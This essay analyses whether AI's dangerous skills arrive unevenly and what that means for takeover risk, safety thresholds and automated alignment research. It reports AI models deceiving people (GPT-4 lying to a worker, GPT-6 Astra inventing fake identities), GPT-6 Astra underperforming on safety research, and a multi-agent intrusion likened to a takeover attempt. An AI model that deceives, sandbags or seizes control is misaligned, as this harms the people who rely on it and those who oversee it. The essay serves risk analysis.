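| April 2026 | Taking over a weakly defended network | Test | Strong |
| July 2026 | Coordinated intrusion by many agents | Real event | Strong |
| September 2026 | Deception over many steps | Simulation | Moderate |
| Autumn 2026 | Attacks on governments by people using AI | Real events | Strong that they happened, weak on AI's share of the work |
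| December 2026 | Taking over a well-protected network | Test | Strong in simulation, uncertain elsewhere |

Persuasion, simple lies and biological knowledge came before general reliability. Each needs only a good answer or a short conversation, and text contains many examples of all three. The persuasion trials began around the time agents were still failing nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

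Breaking into whole networks depends on long-horizon agency, so the two capabilities arrived together. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 20-hour network, also had a longer time horizon than any model METR had measured before it. The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6 Astra's fake identities also required many connected steps.

AI has not yet been shown to replicate itself completely or to give novices substantial help in a laboratory. Most of Bostrom's superpowers, in his strong sense, are also unproven. AI research automation, the closest match to intelligence amplification, still depends on people to choose the questions, and agents have not shown superhuman skill at long-term strategy or running a business. The evidence is strongest for social manipulation and hacking, but it covers typed conversations and simulated networks better than elections and well-defended companies.

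The dangerous skills have therefore arrived separately so far, rather than together. Phuong's forecasters, who gave each skill its own date, were closer to what happened. Persuasion and intrusion came early in their range of 2025 to 2029, and self-replication could still arrive within it. The comparison is loose because they forecast scores on particular tests, and later researchers used different ones.

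### Why the dates are uncertain

A model may have a skill for some time before anyone finds the prompt, tools or budget needed to reveal it. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks. Without it, the same model solved the sixth on every attempt. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise told their models to use a strategy that earlier research had found most persuasive, and a less careful test might have missed the AI's advantage.

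Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in ability. Between April and May 2026, AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

Tests can also overstate a model's skill when they leave out what makes the real task difficult. In biology, forecasters have erred in both directions. They expected models to take at least five years longer than they did to match top virologists on a written test, then expected novices with AI to succeed about five times as often as they did. A good test result shows that a model had the tested skill by that date, but the skill may not become useful to an attacker until much later, or until someone solves the problems the test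 left out.

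## Does an uneven set of abilities make AI safer or more dangerous?

Whether uneven abilities make AI safer depends on which skills a harm requires and whether people can supply any that the AI lacks. Suppose that in one case four skills arrive in years 1, 3, 4 and 9, and in another all four arrive on the average date, year 4.25.

| What the harm requires | Uneven arrival | Even arrival |
|---|---|---|
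| All four skills | Year 9 | Year 4.25 |
| Any one of the skills | Year 1 | Year 4.25 |
| All four, but people can supply the last | Year 4 | Year 4.25 |

Unevenness delays the first kind of harm by nearly five years and makes the second arrive more than three years earlier. It hardly affects the third, because nobody has to wait for the slowest skill to develop.

Most real harms could happen by several routes. For each route, find the date of the last skill that the machine itself must have. The harm becomes possible on the earliest of those dates:

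date of harm = earliest, over all routes, of (latest arrival among the skills the machine needs)

Finding another route can move this date earlier but not later. An analyst who correctly predicts when each skill will arrive but misses a route will therefore tend to expect the harm too late.

People can supply a motive as well as a skill. *The Dispossessed Capable* (Harman, 2026) discusses a point made by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the people able to cause mass destruction seldom want to. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the ability and one in 100,000 has the motive. In a country of 100 million, 10,000 people have the ability and 1,000 have the motive. If ability and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, and it is lower if Amodei is right. An AI that gave everyone the ability would raise that number to 1,000.

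### Why gaps might protect people

A missing skill limits every harm that requires it. An AI that can't repair a power station, for example, still needs the people who can.

Gaps in AI's abilities may also give warning of more capable systems. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at a task, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. Many people want useful AI, so they will put the mediocre version to work as soon as they can. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be hard to overlook.

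Safety testing relies on a similar idea. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a system is safe. One is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in tests. The other is that weaker versions of a dangerous capability will appear first, giving evaluators warning.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought developers might never need to combine all the skills in one agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job, such as translating a book or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research could become automatic without any single system pursuing goals of its own. People could also use one service to check another. Developers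 would decide which skills each service gets, so unevenness would be partly a design choice.

A different hope is that AI will become useful for safety research before it becomes uncontrollable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that an AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. One of his reasons is that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, presumably to keep its successors loyal. He concludes that someone will probably have an AI capable of this work for at least some time before any loss of control, but warns that they may fail to safely get it to do the work.

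His argument gives an order but not the length of the gap, which matters because the same AI could speed up the research that makes AI more capable. As a rough guide, if developers can use the AI safely:

safety work done = gap at the normal pace × (speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of capabilities research)

Suppose the gap would last five years at the normal pace. If AI makes both safety and capabilities research ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to six months but still contains five years' worth of safety work. If capabilities research speeds up tenfold but safety research only twofold, the gap contains one year's worth. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* explicitly focuses on this ratio, and aims for AI to be able to fully automate safety work sooner relative to more dangerous milestones.

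Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the world to have much more time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to adopt those products, each of which takes time. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Safety concerns slow adoption further. An American tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tests were too easy because the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

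Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but think people can limit that power. They recommend ordinary engineering methods, such as giving software only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. In *At a glance*, they state that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

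### Why gaps might not help

Slow adoption protects people best from harms that require many organisations to hand over control to AI. It protects them less from attackers, who can use AI to break into a hospital's network even if the hospital has never adopted AI.

A dangerous AI doesn't need every human skill. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lists hacking, persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as advantages that AI systems might have over people. He thinks the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control. Neither difference is a matter of skill, so a takeover attempt might not require any new capability, although a successful one probably would.

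A model's success rate on a task can also jump when it gains the last skill it lacked. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a model succeeds 95 per cent of the time at three of them but only 2 per cent at the fourth. It completes the whole attack 1.7 per cent of the time (0.95³ × 0.02). If its success at the fourth step rises to 90 per cent, the total rises to 77 per cent. Christiano's mediocre stage may therefore be very short for a task that combines several skills, even if each skill improves gradually. On the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, models went from complete failure to success in every completed run within a single generation.

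Eliezer Yudkowsky expected more than one gap in an AI's abilities to close at a time. He has long argued from human evolution that general ability brings many skills with it. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to make stone tools and outwit each other, yet people with much the same brains later built nuclear reactors and flew to the Moon. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he warned that rapid gains in capability could simultaneously break many of the conditions that safety methods depend on, so methods that worked on a system with uneven abilities might fail together.

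Christiano answered the evolutionary argument in 2018. He argued that for most of human evolution, skill at building technology brought little reproductive advantage, so a large improvement in it could go unmade until conditions changed. AI developers work directly on useful skills and are less likely to miss such an improvement. This is a good reason to doubt a single enormous jump, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because many people looking for improvements may also find them quickly.

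If AI becomes good at programming early, it could speed up the research that leads to the remaining skills. If the fourth skill in the example is five years away when the third arrives in year 4, and AI then makes research twice as fast, the fourth skill arrives in year 6.5 instead of year 9. If research becomes five times as fast, it arrives in year 5. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that competition may push companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents, making human oversight less effective just as progress speeds up.

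AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that companies can judge capabilities research by objective results, eventually including revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment research depends more on human judgement, and a serious failure might leave no chance to try again. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He is fairly hopeful about automating alignment work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, but less hopeful about conceptual work, which they can judge only by thinking about it.

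*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) warns that mistakes in such work could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Companies might then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. *AI #194* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. If models are worse at safety research than at comparable work, the ratio in the formula falls, whatever the cause.

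Visible weaknesses can also make people complacent. Someone who has watched a company's robot fumble with cutlery may struggle to take that company's hacking results seriously. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a related danger for researchers, who might hand their work to AI, see it go well at first, and stop checking carefully. Even Narayanan, who thinks slow adoption gives society plenty of time to respond, writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that people often waste that time and then panic.

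### Do weak robots limit an AI's power?

To do without people, an AI would need machines to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Robots can't do this work reliably, so weak robotics could be a major safeguard if any lasting takeover would require them. The opposing view is that people could do the physical work under AI direction, at least until better robots arrive.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, make the most detailed case for the second view. They expect AI to automate mental work before physical work, partly because of the difference in data. AI could then direct human workers, watching them through phone cameras and giving each one instant advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate three gains in physical output:

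- About twofold from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best.
- About threefold from running whole organisations as well as the best firms.
- About twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round to about ten. This probably counts some gains twice, since the best firms are the best partly because they have good workers. The third gain comes from more people working rather than from better direction. But even a rough estimate is enough to show that manual work could expand before robots improve.

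The laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant benefit is some evidence against rapid gains of this kind. An AI that watched every movement might help much more than the models in that trial did. Still, the result suggests that people can't easily turn an AI's knowledge into skilled manual work.

In the next stage, robots would build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating factories could initially double it in about a year. They expect between one and five doublings before robots become cheap enough for the growth rate to double. Growing from about five million robots to a billion takes 7.6 doublings.

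| Growth | Time from 5 million robots to 1 billion |
|---|---|
| Doubling every six years | 46 years |
| Doubling every year | 7.6 years |
| Doubling every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | 4.9 years |

The faster scenarios assume that machines can already do every step of making robots and that materials don't run short, so a single job that machines can't do could hold up this stage. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough note and are not confident of its conclusions. Even they expect that producing millions of humanoids would take years after someone develops a perfect one.

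Weak robotics is a real obstacle to replacing people, but it offers little protection against an AI that gets people to act for it. In a staged test in 2023, GPT-4 lied to a worker to get help with a visual puzzle. Software can also affect the physical world without a dexterous hand, through phones, bank accounts, drones and industrial control systems.

Relying on human workers leaves an important check, because they can refuse orders or notice something wrong. That check is weaker if a government or company is using the AI to give the orders. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth. If so, the governments least willing to let workers object might be the first to get around the limits of robotics.

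### Do thresholds for single skills catch combinations?

AI companies usually set their safety thresholds one skill at a time. A sketch of such "tripwires" from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes them as educated guesses for companies to refine as they learn more. It recommends tests that are easy to run, backed up by more demanding ones. A model that fails the easy-to-run tests should be very likely to fail the demanding ones too.

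A threshold for one skill can cover every combination of skills that requires it. If an attack requires expert-level hacking, evaluators can rule it out by showing that a model lacks that skill, without testing hacking in combination with persuasion and planning. This method fails if another skill can substitute for hacking or if a person can do the hacking for the model.

Scoring abilities separately can understate or overstate what a model can do when it combines them. Suppose a company sets its threshold for each ability at 50 per cent success. A model with three independent ways into a network, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, stays below the threshold on all three, but its chance of getting in by at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. A second model succeeds at 60 per cent on each of four skills and crosses every threshold, but if an attack needs all four, it succeeds only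 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent, of the time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models separately for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Yet persuasion can help a model break into computer systems, because a model that can talk someone into installing a program needs less skill at finding technical flaws. In a simulation, for example, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers.

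Defenders of thresholds can answer that evaluators also test AI on whole tasks. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks test many skills together, and a simulation of this kind revealed GPT-6 Astra's deception. This is the best available answer, but testers can't cover every combination. Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and different tools or human helpers add more. A test of one agent also can't show what hundreds will do together, and the Hugging Face attack depended on about 700 agents.

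Some dangers aren't on the list. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology noted in September 2025 that the harms of chatbot companions had surprised most observers, while widely predicted election manipulation had not happened. In late 2026 American agencies and technology companies urged a rapid switch to new encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, thought the details were still unclear, but took the episode as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered in advance. Thresholds for single skills are therefore most useful as a minimum, alongside tests of whole attacks and limits on what agents can access.

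### How the predictions fared

Most of these writers described an order or a mechanism and made no specific predictions for 2025 or 2026, so the events of those years test their ideas only loosely.

| Who | Expectation | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Mediocre performance before excellence | Right for hacking and mathematics, but world output is nowhere near doubling in four years |
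| Drexler | Separate services instead of one general agent | Mostly wrong, since single models now combine many skills |
| Yudkowsky | General ability brings many skills together | Partly right for mental work, but the skills arrived over several years |
| Carlsmith | AI capable of expert-level alignment research before any loss of control | Undecided: agents do well on problems with a clear score, badly on open-ended ones |
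| Davidson and Hadshar | Mental work automated before physical work | Right so far |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow economic change, with most risk coming from deployment | Broadly right about the economy, doubtful about the source of risk |

Drexler's picture is still accurate in one respect, because developers often split a job among several agents that each do a limited part. But a single model, GPT-6.2 Astra, can take over a simulated company network, answer financial analysts' questions and steer a humanoid robot around a warehouse. Pretraining on text made it cheaper to improve many skills in one model than to build a separate service for each.

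Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction still held in 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models forecast better than the general public but worse than superforecasters. The gap with superforecasters was narrowing, and the institute projected that it would close around mid-2027.

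The persuasion experiments came close to refuting the second prediction. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donation tests because people often give to charity voluntarily. Nobody has run a trial in which AI and experts compete to talk people into something clearly bad for them, because it would be unethical. The prediction is therefore hard to test, and the fact that it hasn't been refuted gives evaluators little reassurance.

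Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most risk comes from deployment held up less well. The developer was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so slow adoption could not have prevented the attack. Better isolation might have, which fits their advice about limiting access.

The two sides have moved further apart since then. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave extremely advanced AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by November 2026 he saw a "reasonable chance" that within a year companies would build systems much better than people at almost everything. He also doubted that existing methods of assessing risk would detect the danger in time. If such systems arrived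 in 2027, that would be hard to reconcile with his 2018 forecast that the economy would visibly boom first.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that he still expected the transformation to take decades, because so many things have to go right before a new capability has effects. That may well be true of useful work in hospitals and law firms. But Christiano's scenario starts inside an AI company, where AI already does much of the programming and few of those delays apply.
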